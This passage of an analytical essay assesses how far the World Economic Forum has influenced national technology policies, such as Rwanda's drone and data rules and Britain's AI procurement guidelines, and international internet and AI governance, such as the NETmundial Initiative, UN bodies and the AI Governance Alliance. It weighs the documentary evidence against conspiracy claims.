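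The further claim that the Forum directed the boycott is much weaker. It rests mainly on the flagship label and the launch at Davos. To support it, critics would need evidence that Forum staff took part in decisions about Twitter, such as meeting minutes or a draft with their comments. Critics can still fairly ask, without assuming a plot, why the Forum lent its name to a body that affected which news sites earned money, and what checks it made.

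Some opponents go further and treat GARM as the censorship arm of the Great Reset. The alliance predates the Great Reset by a year. Its members included platforms that stood to lose money whenever advertisers withdrew, and X wanted to belong to it until shortly before suing. A believer can dismiss these facts as cover, but would then have no way to tell a censorship plan from an advertising dispute between companies.

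### Claims that the questions cannot settle

Asking about mechanism favours organisations that leave few traces. Suppose a critic says that a closed lunch at Davos changed a minister's mind about regulating online platforms. Under the Chatham House Rule, the guests may not reveal who argued for what. If Garsten and Sörbom are right, discretionary governance works partly by keeping outsiders from learning such details. The critic's claim remains unproven, but the Forum can hardly cite the missing details in its own defence when its rules keep them private.

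A claim can also fail the questions without being a conspiracy theory. Song and Cheng treat every crisis as confirmation of the theory, so they do badly on the question about contrary evidence. But they allege no secret plot, and their main claim is about how an economic system works. Readers can criticize their argument's weakness on contrary evidence, which conspiracy theories often share, without calling it a conspiracy theory.

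Asking what evidence would change someone's mind also makes little sense when the person is joking or has not decided whether to believe the claim. Much of what people share about Schwab is parody, and Kumkar and colleagues quote the cultural historian Peter Knight's view that conspiracy belief increasingly sits "between conviction and doubt".

Finally, new evidence can change how the same claim is judged. In early 2021, someone who said that the Forum was privately urging the Dutch government to take a lead in the Great Reset would have had little evidence, and might well have been called a conspiracy theorist. That December, the government released the letters in which the Forum had done so.

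## Evidence from national technology policy

The Dutch letters show that the Forum tried to influence a government, but not that it succeeded. National technology policy is a good area in which to look for successful influence, because the Forum claims particular laws and guidelines as its achievements and the governments concerned have published their own documents.

### How to trace an influence

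Process tracing tests a causal claim by following documents and decisions step by step from the proposed cause to the outcome. A researcher first works out what evidence the cause would have left if it had produced the outcome. If a Forum workshop shaped a country's privacy law, for example, there should be a workshop draft older than the ministry's bill, someone who brought that draft to the ministry, and a clause in the bill that the ministry's earlier versions lacked.

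Some of this evidence would count for more than the rest. If the bill predated the workshop, the claim would fail. If the workshop came first, the claim would remain possible, but so would many other explanations. An email in which the minister said she changed the clause because of the workshop would come close to proof. The lack of such an email would prove little, since people seldom write these things down.

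For the Forum, the evidence forms a ladder with four rungs, from weakest to strongest:

1. Shared vocabulary: officials use the Forum's phrases.
2. Shared text: an official document contains wording or a design that also appears in the Forum's work.
3. Official credit: a government states that the Forum took part.
4. A different outcome: there is reason to think that without the Forum the policy would have been different, later or absent.

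The Forum has influenced a policy only if the policy would have been different without it. Governments may credit the Forum out of courtesy, and wording shared by a policy and a Forum publication may have come from either side, because government officials help to write many of the Forum's publications.

### A network that governments mostly run

The 4IR Network began in March 2017 with a single centre in San Francisco. By June 2018 it had attracted 61 companies and several governments, including those of Rwanda, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to the World Economic Forum's *Brazil, Denmark, UAE Join Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018). Blackman (2019) reported in *World Economic Forum’s new Industry 4.0 policy bureau puts focus on AI* that members sent employees to San Francisco for 12 to 18 months to work on project teams. Members also committed to piloting what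 the teams produced. By 2019 the network had more than 100 members, 80 of them companies, including Amazon Web Services, Netflix and Visa.

Forum staff and these visiting fellows typically begin a project by writing a draft. A government or company tests it, the team revises it, and the Forum offers the result to others. Many pilots never become rules. In Rwanda, for instance, the health company Babylon applied a Forum framework for medical chatbots to a service that handled over 4,000 consultations a day. The pilot placed no obligation on other providers, and perhaps none on Babylon.

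National centres soon took over much of the work. In 2022 the network had 15 centres, 12 of them co-hosted and co-financed by national public or private bodies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2021-2022* (2022). The Forum shared the Indian and Japanese centres with those countries' governments and ran only the San Francisco centre alone. In its June 2026 impact report, the Forum describes the 24 current centres as independent and names itself as host of only one, in India. Ministries host the centres in Oman, Qatar, Rwanda and Ukraine. Five centres joined in January 2026, including one at Imperial College London and one in Paris under VivaTech, which runs a technology fair.

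Although the number of centres grew, six of the 15 from 2022 are missing from the 2026 list: Brazil, Japan, Kazakhstan, Norway, Turkey and San Francisco itself.

Because governments run so many centres, it is hard to say whose achievements these are, as Serbia's reform of sick leave shows. Employees there used to carry papers between their doctor, their employer and the health insurance fund, and a new law makes the three exchange data electronically. The Forum reports that its Serbian centre led the reform "end to end", from defining the problem to the law and the software, and consulted more than 500 people. It estimates that employers will save between $7.5 million and $18 million a year. But the Serbian government's office for information technology hosts the centre, so the Forum may be describing only a government office doing its job. The office's director praises the law in the Forum's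 report without mentioning any help from the Forum.

The Serbian case study is also the only one of the report's 13 that describes a new law. Most of the others are about training courses, start-up competitions, reports and national plans.

### Counting the protocols

In January 2020 the Forum announced that the network had "created or piloted" a set of governance protocols, its term for model rules and frameworks. The announcement, *More than 20 Governance Protocols Created or Piloted to Accelerate Impact* (World Economic Forum, 2020), is inconsistent about the number, giving "more than 20" in the headline, "up to 20" in the summary and "almost 20" in the main text.

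The list that follows has 28 entries. Five begin with "New initiatives" and describe work that had barely started. Others describe unfinished work, such as a paper on driverless cars that San Francisco's transport agency had yet to publish and an Israeli regulation that officials were still drafting. Many of the rest are toolkits for companies, including one that helps board members oversee their firm's use of artificial intelligence.

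Only one of the 28 entries describes a binding rule already in force, Rwanda's regulation of drones. Two more concern voluntary official guidance: Singapore's model framework for companies that use artificial intelligence, and standards the United Kingdom was testing for governments that buy it. The phrase "created or piloted" is accurate for most of the list, but a team can create a protocol just by publishing it, even if no government ever uses it.

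The count is not fair evidence of failure, because the first centre was less than three years old at the time and legislation often takes longer than that. By 2022 the Forum was reporting that Japan's government, on the advice of the Japanese centre, had made agile governance one of its five principles for digital transformation. It also said that Interpol had adopted its framework for facial recognition and "mandated" it in 190 member countries. Interpol helps police forces cooperate and cannot legislate for its members, so the claim of a mandate needs more support than the Forum gives it.

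### Rwanda's drones

Rwanda's drone regulation is the Forum's strongest case and the one with the best independent research. The Forum calls the regulation performance-based, a term for rules that set a level of safety and let operators show how they will reach it, instead of requiring, for example, that a drone carry a particular device. The regulator then does not have to rewrite the rule for every new design.

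The World Economic Forum's *Revamping drone regulations for innovation and safety* gives the Forum's account of how Rwanda changed its drone rules. In 2016 the Rwandan government hired Zipline, a Californian start-up, to fly blood and medicines to rural hospitals. The flights saved so many lives that the government decided to overhaul its drone rules. From 2017 the Forum's specialists helped design a new framework, which the government approved in January 2018.

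Lockhart, While and colleagues (2021) give a different account in *Making space for drones*. The geographers visited Rwanda and Tanzania in 2018 and interviewed officials and drone operators. They write that the idea came from Jonathan Ledgard, a former Africa correspondent for *The Economist* who had access to President Paul Kagame. The government agreed to pay a third of the cost of Ledgard's scheme, about $2.2 million, but he could not raise the rest. Zipline then approached the government through him and won a contract.

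Rwanda's 2016 rules drew on guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. They required pilots to keep their drones in sight, which would have made deliveries impossible, so regulators avoided this by classing Zipline's drones as state aircraft. The 2018 rules let other companies fly drones out of sight if air traffic control approved, the drone could detect and avoid obstacles, it flew from a suitable site, and the pilot had a direct telephone link to the controllers.

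Lockhart and colleagues attribute the change to Kagame's support, generous public contracts, tight state control over drone ownership, and patient cooperation between Zipline and the aviation authority. They mention the Forum only as an organisation that praised the result. But they were studying how the airspace opened up, not who drafted each clause, so their failure to mention the Forum as a drafter is weak evidence that it did no drafting.

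Rwandan officials give the Forum some credit. CIO Africa's *Rwanda Takes Lead Adopting Performance-Based Drone Regulation* reports that the technology minister at the time said the government had developed the rules "in consultation with" the Forum's centre, a weaker claim than the Forum's own "co-designed". *Five years later, Rwandan government, Zipline International have created instant logistics*, an opinion piece in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times by Zipline's head of regulatory affairs for Africa, recounts how the aviation authority started from ICAO's manual and then worked with Zipline, ICAO and the Forum. It gives Zipline a large role, as might be expected from a company employee. A safety official at the aviation authority told DroneLife (2020) about steering committees that brought the industry into the rule-making.

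The Forum therefore has official credit for the drone regulation, but the evidence that it changed the outcome is weaker. Zipline was flying before the Forum became involved, so the deliveries would almost certainly have continued without it, although the Forum's 2020 list counts their 200-fold growth among the regulation's effects. By the Forum's own account, the government had also decided to change the rules before seeking help. The Forum could still have influenced the form of the new rules and perhaps their timing. A general permission for any qualified operator is better than another exception for one company, and the Forum's specialists may well have suggested it. When Lockhart and colleagues were writing, however, no other company had matched Zipline's commercial success in Rwanda.

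The Forum quotes a Tanzanian aviation official who said that his country had used Rwanda's framework and Kenya's work as models for its own. Yet the rules Tanzania published in late 2018 tightened control by requiring security vetting and regular licence renewal, and operators still needed exceptional approval for many flights. The World Bank had helped stage a large drone event on Lake Victoria that October, partly to win over the regulators, but they were largely unpersuaded. The organisers later moved the next event to Rwanda. A flexible model and powerful foreign supporters evidently did not overcome the national regulator's objections in Tanzania. The Rwandan government's desire for drones seems to have mattered more than who supplied the model.

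### Rwanda's data law and its policy on artificial intelligence

Rwanda's data protection law took effect on 15 October 2021. The World Economic Forum has described its part in the law in several ways. On one web page, it wrote that its Rwandan centre had been "working with" the technology ministry. The Forum's *Rwanda Launches Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution, Joins Global Network* (2022) says the centre played "a leading role" in developing the law, and the annual report for the same year says it "led the development".

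As in Serbia, the claim is ambiguous because the ministry hosts the centre. The centre's staff could have led the work while effectively acting as Rwandan civil servants, or they could have brought in a draft from San Francisco. The minister, Paula Ingabire, praised the law in a statement quoted in two Forum publications, but the statement does not mention the Forum.

The content of the law suggests other sources too. It resembles the European Union's data protection regulation, which many countries had already imitated, so Rwanda would probably have passed something similar without the Forum. It also requires organisations to store personal data inside Rwanda unless the supervisory authority lets them store it abroad. That is an odd result for a project meant to help data cross borders, and the Forum presents its work on the law under the heading "Cross-Border Data Flows". On that point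 at least, Rwandan officials seem to have followed their own preferences. The public evidence that the Forum influenced this law consists mostly of the Forum's own statements, with little acknowledgement from officials.

The national policy on artificial intelligence is better documented. Rwanda's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) states that the technology ministry, MINICT, developed it with the country's utilities regulator. The policy clearly credits the Forum's Rwandan centre as a supporter, but lists it second of three, after a programme of the German development agency GIZ and before The Future Society, a non-profit organisation. The Forum wrote in 2022 that the centre was "co-designing" the policy, and later called the centre a "key contributor", alongside GIZ. A French Treasury note (DG Trésor) names GIZ, not the Forum, as the main foreign partner for artificial intelligence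 in Rwanda.

These contributions are hard to separate because GIZ and the Gates Foundation are also partners of the Rwandan centre. German money or advice could have reached the ministry through a centre that carries the Forum's name. A researcher would have to compare successive drafts to find out who proposed what.

The centre's most lasting effect may be on the government's capacity to make policy. The UN Development Programme judges in its *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) that the centre improves Rwanda's ability to design and test policies on artificial intelligence and data. The assessment does not trace any particular rule to the centre. Still, a small government with few specialists could gain a lot from a permanent team that knows the subject, and the team's way of thinking could influence many later decisions, even if its effect on any one of them is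 hard to detect.

### Britain's guidelines for buying artificial intelligence

The United Kingdom provides the clearest official statement that government guidance began with a Forum project. Its Office for AI developed a guide for public bodies that buy artificial intelligence, with the Forum's San Francisco centre and several British agencies. According to the office's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, the work grew out of a Forum project called "Unlocking public sector AI". The government launched the guidelines as a "living document" that it would pilot and update, according to Computer Weekly's *Government launches guidelines for AI procurement*.

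The Forum published a longer version for governments everywhere, *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020). Fellows from the Office for AI, Deloitte and the software company Salesforce worked on it with Forum staff, and the Office for AI says it "co-created" the toolkit. Since British officials helped to write both the British and the Forum documents, similar wording in the two would show little about who influenced whom.

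The official statement about how the work began is some evidence that Britain might not have had such guidelines at that time without the Forum's project. But it might have written them a year or two later anyway, because it had already published a guide to using artificial intelligence and a framework for data ethics, and advice on buying the technology was an obvious next step. The Forum's most plausible effect was to bring the guidelines forward and give them an international audience.

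Critics of corporate capture can examine the same record. Deloitte, Salesforce and Splunk all sell services to governments, and Splunk, a data company, helped to convene the workshops. Comparing the drafts from before and after the workshops would show whether any requirement for suppliers became weaker.

According to the World Economic Forum (2020), Dubai's water and electricity authority tried the guidelines on a proposal for a chatbot, and the São Paulo metro and a hospital in the city tested the toolkit. These trials show that officials found it worth trying. A researcher would need to compare tenders and contracts from before and after the trials to find out whether it changed what they bought.

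### South Africa's commission

South Africa adopted Schwab's phrase more prominently than almost any other country. In 2019 President Cyril Ramaphosa appointed a Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which he chaired. Its recommendations, published in 2020, included an institute for artificial intelligence and more investment in skills and digital infrastructure.

The commission's name clearly shows that it shared vocabulary with the Forum, but many governments without such a commission have wanted the same things. South Africa also had a centre in the Forum's network by January 2020, and the present one, at the University of Pretoria, opened in 2025. The Forum and South African officials were therefore certainly in contact, but this does not show that the Forum recommended any particular policy. A stronger case would require a proposal in the commission's report that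 came from the Forum and that South African officials had not already been considering.

### The Known Traveller pilot

The Forum's part in the Known Traveller Digital Identity project, by contrast, is beyond doubt, but the project changed no policy. The project came out of a Forum working group on travel security that began in 2015. In January 2018 the Forum announced that Canada and the Netherlands would test the idea. It had consulted Google, Interpol, Marriott, the airlines' trade association and others about the design, according to the World Economic Forum's *Canada to Test Advancements in Biometrics and Blockchain to Welcome International Travellers* (2018).

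The two governments explained the plan to other states in ICAO's *Bi-National Cooperation on the World Economic Forum Known Traveller Digital Identity* (2019). A traveller would keep identity data from an electronic passport in a digital wallet. Whenever a trusted authority, such as a border agency, checked the traveller, it would add a confirmation to the wallet. A traveller with many confirmations could share them before a flight, and officials could speed up the checks if they judged the traveller a low risk. The governments hoped for up to 10,000 complete journeys over six months, and for the first journey without a physical passport to take place in 2020.

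Sharing would be voluntary, but the governments expected border officers to concentrate on passengers "who are less known, and who might potentially present higher risk". A traveller who kept such data private might therefore have faced closer checks. This is a reasonable objection to the design and does not depend on believing in a secret plan.

In June 2019 the partners launched a consortium in Montreal and demonstrated the system at the city's airport. Canada put the project on hold in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped almost all travel. The Forum still published a paper in October 2021, *Accelerating the Transition to Digital Credentials for Travel*, to share "lessons from this pilot". In September 2022 a Dutch minister said his government had no concrete plans to carry out the pilot, according to Biometric Update's *No plans to revive World Economic Forum’s user-controlled airport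 digital ID pilot*. Canada's transport department insisted for a time that the project was ongoing, according to ID Tech Wire's *Transport Canada insists biometric traveler ID project is ongoing*.

Both governments told the Forum in April 2023 that they were leaving, citing limited resources, travel restrictions and competing priorities. According to a written answer in the Canadian parliament, reproduced by openparliament.ca, the project "never launched" and collected no data. Canada's transport department had spent about $640,000 on it, against a reported budget of $105 million. The Forum's reference to a pilot presumably covers the preparations and the demonstration, so "piloted" in a list of achievements may not mean that a project launched.

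In January 2024 the Dutch airline KLM began a three-month trial of digital travel credentials on flights from Montreal to the Netherlands, with the Dutch government and the airport as partners. According to the Canadian answer, the Forum was not involved "in any capacity". Canada and the Netherlands had been helping ICAO develop its own standard for such credentials since before the Forum's project stalled.

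The Forum set the agenda in this case, and official sources credit it with doing so. It put its own design in front of two governments, which signed letters of intent, assigned staff and spent public money. But both governments later withdrew and pursued a similar aim without the Forum. The belief that the Forum can impose digital identity on the world is hard to reconcile with two friendly governments dropping its best-known project by sending notice.

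### Did governments already want these policies?

A rival explanation is that governments mostly use the Forum's name to promote policies they have already chosen. The Forum advertises this benefit, offering organisations that set up a centre "co-branding and enhanced international visibility". Rwanda has had a good deal of both. It hosted an African drone event in 2020, and in April 2025 its centre and the technology ministry held a summit on artificial intelligence with more than 2,000 delegates. According to Lockhart and colleagues, Kagame's government wants Rwanda to be known as a leader in technology, as part of a long-standing plan for economic development.

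This explanation fits the drone regulation well, since the government had chosen delivery drones before the Forum arrived. It also fits the Serbian law and probably South Africa's commission. It accounts for the end of the Known Traveller project too, because governments that wanted easier travel had no reason to stay with the Forum once other ways to achieve it looked better. It is least convincing for the British guidelines, because the government itself traces them to a Forum project.

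The two explanations can both be true of one policy. Suppose a technology minister wants flexible drone rules and a cautious aviation regulator does not. The minister invites the Forum's specialists and announces the partnership at Davos, and the regulator gives way to avoid embarrassing the government. The policy was the minister's from the start, but without the Forum the regulator might have won. The Forum would have real influence in such a case, but only by helping one part of a government against another, and only where someone in office already agreed with it.

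### Records that would settle the matter

The most useful records would be dated drafts. For the drone regulation, a researcher would want the Rwandan aviation authority's drafts from 2016 to January 2018, with comments from the Forum, Zipline and ICAO. The Forum's claim to have co-designed the rule would be strong if the general permission for flights beyond the pilot's sight first appeared in its comments, but much weaker if the permission had already appeared in a draft by the authority or a request from Zipline. The same comparison would work for the data law and the artificial intelligence policy.

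The fellows' contracts would also help, because they should show who paid each fellow, who instructed them, and whether a fellow from a company could work on rules that affected that company's sales. Minutes and internal memos could show whether officials had considered other models and why they rejected them. Britain and Rwanda both have access-to-information laws, so researchers could request at least some of these records without waiting for the Forum to publish them.

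Comparisons between countries could partly make up for missing or secret records, starting with the six centres that dropped off the Forum's list after 2022. If the centres changed policy, Brazil, Japan, Kazakhstan and Turkey should have become slower to adopt the kind of rules the Forum promotes than similar countries that kept their centres. Researchers would first have to find out why each centre left the list, since a government might have closed its centre because it had lost interest in technology policy.

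## Evidence from international rules for the internet and artificial intelligence

One enthusiastic minister may be enough to get a country to try the Forum's ideas. International rules are harder to influence because many governments have to agree to them, and rules for the internet also need the cooperation of the engineers and companies that run it. The Forum has tried at least twice to gain a role in shaping such rules, by helping to found a body for internet policy in 2014 and by bringing companies and officials together on artificial intelligence since 2023. Between the start of these two efforts, campaigners thought they recognised its ideas in a UN plan.

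### The NETmundial Initiative

In 2013 the American contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the US government was monitoring internet traffic around the world. Brazil responded by hosting NETmundial, a conference on internet governance, in São Paulo in April 2014. It drew 1,500 people from governments, companies, international organisations and civil society, according to Pohle, a researcher on internet governance. Many observers praised its openness. The participants agreed on a set of principles and a roadmap but created no organisation to carry them out.

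Fadi Chehadé, then chief executive of ICANN, wanted to build a global initiative on internet governance. Before the launch, he argued in *How can we safeguard the future of the internet?*, published on the World Economic Forum's website, that such an initiative would let ICANN share its leading role with others. The Forum agreed to host it. Benton's *New Initiative on Internet Governance* summarises the announcement, in which the Forum promised a place where leaders from many regions and sectors could deal with new policy problems together.

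APC, an international network of civil society groups, was invited to the planning meeting in Geneva that August but did not attend. It complained that the organisers had published details only after a leak, that most participants came from Europe and North America, and that business far outweighed civil society. It also asked whether a body dominated by governments and companies would ever propose something that hurt them, such as stronger data protection. But it wished the meeting success and offered to help, because it thought the Forum could interest business leaders who had so far ignored internet governance.

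ICANN, the Forum and CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, launched the NETmundial Initiative on 6 November 2014. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, found that their agreement required each of them to pay $201,667 and lend one employee at least half-time. A council of 25 would guide the project. Five of its seats were to be permanent, with one each for the three founders, the internet's technical organisations and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. People soon began to call it a Security Council for the internet.

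The Internet Society (2014), a membership organisation that supports the development of the internet and its technical standards, refused on 16 November to join or endorse the council. Its trustees thought the internet's strength was that people could settle problems close to where they arose, so they did not believe any single platform could coordinate or govern every internet issue. They doubted that the founders were acting openly or accountably, and wanted everyone to concentrate on the more urgent job of ending the US government's oversight of the system of names and addresses.

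On 1 December the founders gave up their permanent seats. The Register's *ICANN and co U-turn on permanent seats for 'net 'UN Security Council'* (2014) reported that by then they had received only 17 applications for the council, despite extending the deadline, and three project proposals. Three days later the Internet Architecture Board, or IAB (2014), a committee of engineers that oversees the internet's technical design, also refused to take part. Its members thought a website for sharing solutions might be useful, but that a highly structured council could put people off before a broad discussion had started. The IAB refused even though the founders had already given up the permanent seats, so those seats cannot have been the only problem.

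The council that eventually met in 2015 had 23 members, including Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba; Penny Pritzker, the US commerce secretary; and Lu Wei, who ran China's internet regulator. The seats meant for the technical organisations and the IGF stayed empty. The council ruled out making policy itself, and its main product was an online map of solutions to internet problems.

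In February 2016 the NETmundial Initiative (NMI) met in Madrid to discuss the withdrawal of both the Forum and ICANN. Domain Mondo's *NETmundial Initiative WEF and ICANN* (2016), a blog post critical of ICANN's leadership, reproduces the outcome, which was that the founders would stop paying on 30 June and CGI.br might host the project. The post also contains tweets from an observer who reported that the US official Lawrence Strickling asked, "if nobody wants NMI, then why do we persist?" By August the initiative was looking for somebody to take over the map.

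### Why the famous names were not enough

The organisers evidently had little trouble attracting powerful people, but they failed to win over the people who already ran the internet's technical side. These people had their own meetings and procedures and did not need a new council. The Internet Society lost almost nothing by refusing, whereas a minister who declines an invitation to Davos may miss some useful conversations. This fits Garsten and Sörbom's view that the Forum has authority only while others recognise it.

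The most damaging refusals came from other unelected bodies, which defended their own way of working. Voters and parliaments played no part in stopping the initiative. Business was divided too, although a class theorist would have expected companies to welcome a new place to coordinate. The International Chamber of Commerce's group on internet policy sent the founders a long list of questions, and NetChoice, which lobbies for online companies, wanted ICANN to give up its leading role.

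This failure is limited evidence about the Forum, however, because Chehadé was the main driver of the project and many critics were objecting to ICANN's ambitions rather than the Forum's. It shows that the Forum and its partners could not establish a new institution when the existing ones objected. It is little help in judging how often quieter methods work, because people can openly refuse to support a new council but have nothing to refuse when a private conversation changes a minister's mind.

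Pohle expected the initiative to have only a "marginal political impact" but thought the quarrel was useful. Supporters of multistakeholder governance, who had mostly been arguing with people who wanted governments in charge, were now debating among themselves who gets heard in a process supposedly open to everyone. She pointed out that many developing countries lack the independent civil society groups and strong companies that such processes rely on, so opening a process to non-state groups can make it even more Western.

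### The UN's plan for a high-level body

The Forum's 2010 Global Redesign report had proposed starting with the internet. It recommended mixed bodies for global problems "with an online dimension" and predicted that these bodies would become the normal form of international cooperation as more problems moved online. In 2021, campaigners thought the UN was about to do what the NETmundial Initiative had failed to do.

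Guterres had appointed a panel on digital cooperation in 2018, with Jack Ma and the philanthropist Melinda Gates as its chairs. His 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* built on the panel's work and proposed a "strategic and empowered" high-level body connected to the IGF. This body would address urgent issues, follow up on the IGF's discussions, and pass proposed policies to institutions that could adopt them.

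In an open letter in March 2021, more than 170 civil society groups asked him to drop the idea. ALAI's *Opposition to a Big Tech dominated body for global digital governance* reproduces the letter. The first signatories included the Transnational Institute and IT for Change, an Indian organisation that campaigns on digital rights and development.

The signatories based their argument on a UN summit on the information society, held in two parts in 2003 and 2005. It had called for the IGF, where everyone could talk, and a separate process called "enhanced cooperation" for developing international policy, which the signatories thought governments should lead. The IGF began in 2006, but two working groups failed between 2014 and 2018 to agree on how enhanced cooperation should work. This left the UN without a body for making digital policy. The signatories expected the new body to fill that gap,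 and expected people to treat its recommendations as global norms because there were no others. Companies would sit on it as the equals of governments and would probably provide much of its money. IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans* called the likely result "Big Tech governing Big Tech".

An essay on the website Bot Populi raises a deeper objection, that multistakeholder governance gives a say to those with an interest in the subject, whereas democracy entitles people to a say because they will have to live under the rules. That interest may be professional, technical or financial. A company that sells facial recognition clearly has one. So do the people its cameras will scan, but there are millions of them and no obvious way to choose who speaks for them.

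The signatories' claim about the gap in the UN system was better supported than their claim about money. They wrote that the main proposal for running the body linked seats to funding, and saw in it "more than a hint" of a pay-to-play scheme. But the sentence they quoted from that proposal only predicts that senior members would have more incentive to fund the IGF's secretariat, "without making this a requirement at all".

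UN officials denied that the proposed high-level body would be a rival to the IGF. In February 2021, an official from the UN technology envoy's office told a consultation of 226 participants that nobody had ever envisioned the body as separate, according to the IGF's *Open Consultation on the Proposed Multi-stakeholder High-Level Body* (2021). The participants considered three designs: a new group of about 25 people alongside the IGF's existing advisory group, a leadership team of five or six inside that group, or a single structure with two tiers. Some wanted ministers and chief executives on the body so that the IGF's discussions would reach people who could act on them. Others replied that appointing important people from above would undermine a forum meant to work from the bottom up.

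The campaigners' evidence for the Forum's influence was that its 2010 plan and the UN's proposal looked alike. On the ladder used for national policies, that is shared text at most. Ma and Chehadé, who both served on the UN panel, had also both chaired the NETmundial Initiative's council, and Chehadé became an adviser to Schwab after leaving ICANN. Either man could have brought the idea to the panel. But the panel had about 20 members, and mixed bodies had been common in internet governance since the 1990s, so its members hardly needed the Forum to suggest one. Early drafts of the panel's report might show who proposed it.

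### What the UN set up instead

The high-level body became the IGF Leadership Panel, and Guterres appointed its first members for 2022 and 2023. In November 2021, Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change and Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, had asked him to cancel it, according to a post on an ICANN mailing list (Parminder, 2021). Singh wants governments to make digital policy, while Mueller has long opposed government control of the internet, so their agreement suggests that the objections went beyond a preference for state power.

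The panel has ten appointed members and five who serve because they hold another post, such as representatives of the countries that host the IGF, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel*. The IGF lists two private-sector members: the head of e&, a telecoms group from the United Arab Emirates, and a Mexican chief executive who also chaired the International Chamber of Commerce. Government also has two seats, civil society and the technical community have one each, and the rest are "at large" or belong to the chair and vice-chair. The World Economic Forum has no seat. Business may have more influence than its two seats suggest, since the chair, Vint Cerf, who helped invent the internet's basic protocols, joined Google in 2005. The panel advises the IGF, promotes it and helps it raise money. Its fundraising role makes the letter's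 concern about private funding reasonable, but the panel has not become a global regulator.

Governments then negotiated the Global Digital Compact and adopted it in September 2024. They held eight thematic sessions with companies, experts and others. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes how governments nevertheless kept the drafting to themselves and limited everyone else to updates and comments. The Group of 77 and China had insisted that states lead the process. The Forum's corporate partners had wanted a formal role but got a promise of "meaningful participation" for all stakeholders, while governments remained responsible for carrying out the compact.

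The compact also led to two UN bodies on artificial intelligence. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. According to Minkara, they come from companies as well as universities, governments and civil society. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States voted against the appointments and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

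The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations attended. Business groups presented their own views in AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), so they did not need the Forum to speak for them.

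These results are evidence against the claim that the UN was handing digital policy to the Forum. In 2019 the two organisations agreed to advance "standards for digital governance", which gave the Forum a chance to influence them. But five years later governments wrote the main text themselves, and the General Assembly appointed the experts.

But the campaigners did not get everything they wanted. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the commission has about 44 members and pairs heads of state and government with executives from companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. This is close to the arrangement the 2021 letter condemned, although the commission's stated priority is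 the 2.2 billion people still offline.

The Forum's network may have helped a little here. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, launched the commission with the ITU's secretary-general, and Benioff has served on the Forum's board of trustees. But the ITU already had its own model for bringing presidents and chief executives together, a broadband commission that it founded with UNESCO in 2010 and that Kagame co-chaired.

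### The Forum's programmes on artificial intelligence

The Forum launched its AI Governance Alliance of companies, governments, universities and civil society groups in June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. The alliance's first papers, published in January 2024, included a framework that advised developers of generative AI to build in safeguards early, when problems are cheaper to fix. The Forum has since set up a Centre for AI Excellence. In 2026 it has worked on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. In September 2026 it published a report urging governments and companies to form lasting partnerships, much as the directors of the Global Redesign Initiative had done in 2010.

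The alliance began too late to have shaped much of the EU's AI Act, the most important law in the field. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, the month the alliance began, and negotiators agreed on the main points that December, before the alliance published its first papers. The alliance could have influenced the last months of bargaining or the guidance that followed, but not the basic design. Some of the Forum's earlier work, such as its projects on facial recognition and public procurement, came early enough to influence the Act. To show that it did, a researcher would need to find a matching provision and somebody who brought the idea to Brussels.

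The OECD is a useful comparison because its wording can be traced into law. The AI Act's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's almost word for word. According to Natorski, the OECD's original recommendation on artificial intelligence began as an input document drafted by a group of experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. Government committees then revised and adopted it. Companies that wanted to influence the world's AI laws had good reason to send people to that group of experts.

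There is no well-known case of a law, technical standard or summit declaration that took a provision from the alliance in this way. Singapore's government announced a voluntary framework for AI agents at Davos in January 2026, but the location of the announcement is poor evidence of who wrote the framework. The September report is too recent to have had much effect.

An older summit text, the Okinawa Charter of 2000, does mention the Forum. In it, the G8 leaders welcomed the Forum's initiative on the digital divide. The task force that Graz studied had brought its plan to this summit. As the Bot Populi essay recalls, the charter also warned against "undue regulatory interventions" that would hinder private companies. The Forum's members presumably liked that warning, as did other business groups, including one that the leaders praised alongside the Forum. The charter therefore officially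 credits the Forum with contributing, but it does not show that the Forum changed the text.

The Forum could also have influenced how governments talk. Natorski finds Schiølin's three rhetorical strategies, including talk of a new age and of inevitable change, in documents from the UN, the OECD and other organisations. Schwab's book uses all three and came out before most of these documents. But AI companies talk the same way, and the technology has advanced so fast that a diplomat could sincerely write that it is transforming the world without having heard of Schwab.

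### Other routes to governments

Natorski's main finding is that states keep the decisive role in international agreements on artificial intelligence. They choose the subjects, negotiate the texts and control what happens afterwards, while companies and others mostly take part in consultations. When the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, drafted its AI treaty, experts, companies and campaigners helped with the preparations, but governments excluded observers from the most sensitive talks at the request of the United States. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, companies signed a pledge separate from the declarations by leaders and ministers.

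The study is based on public documents, the author's observation of meetings up to mid-2025, and a few anonymous interviews with officials. Its table of international frameworks for artificial intelligence includes no Forum body, but this proves little because the table classifies agreements among states. Natorski also recognises that industry may influence states indirectly. The American negotiators who closed the Council of Europe negotiations to outsiders could still have been defending what American companies wanted, since a government can have the final say over a text but get most of its ideas about it from companies.

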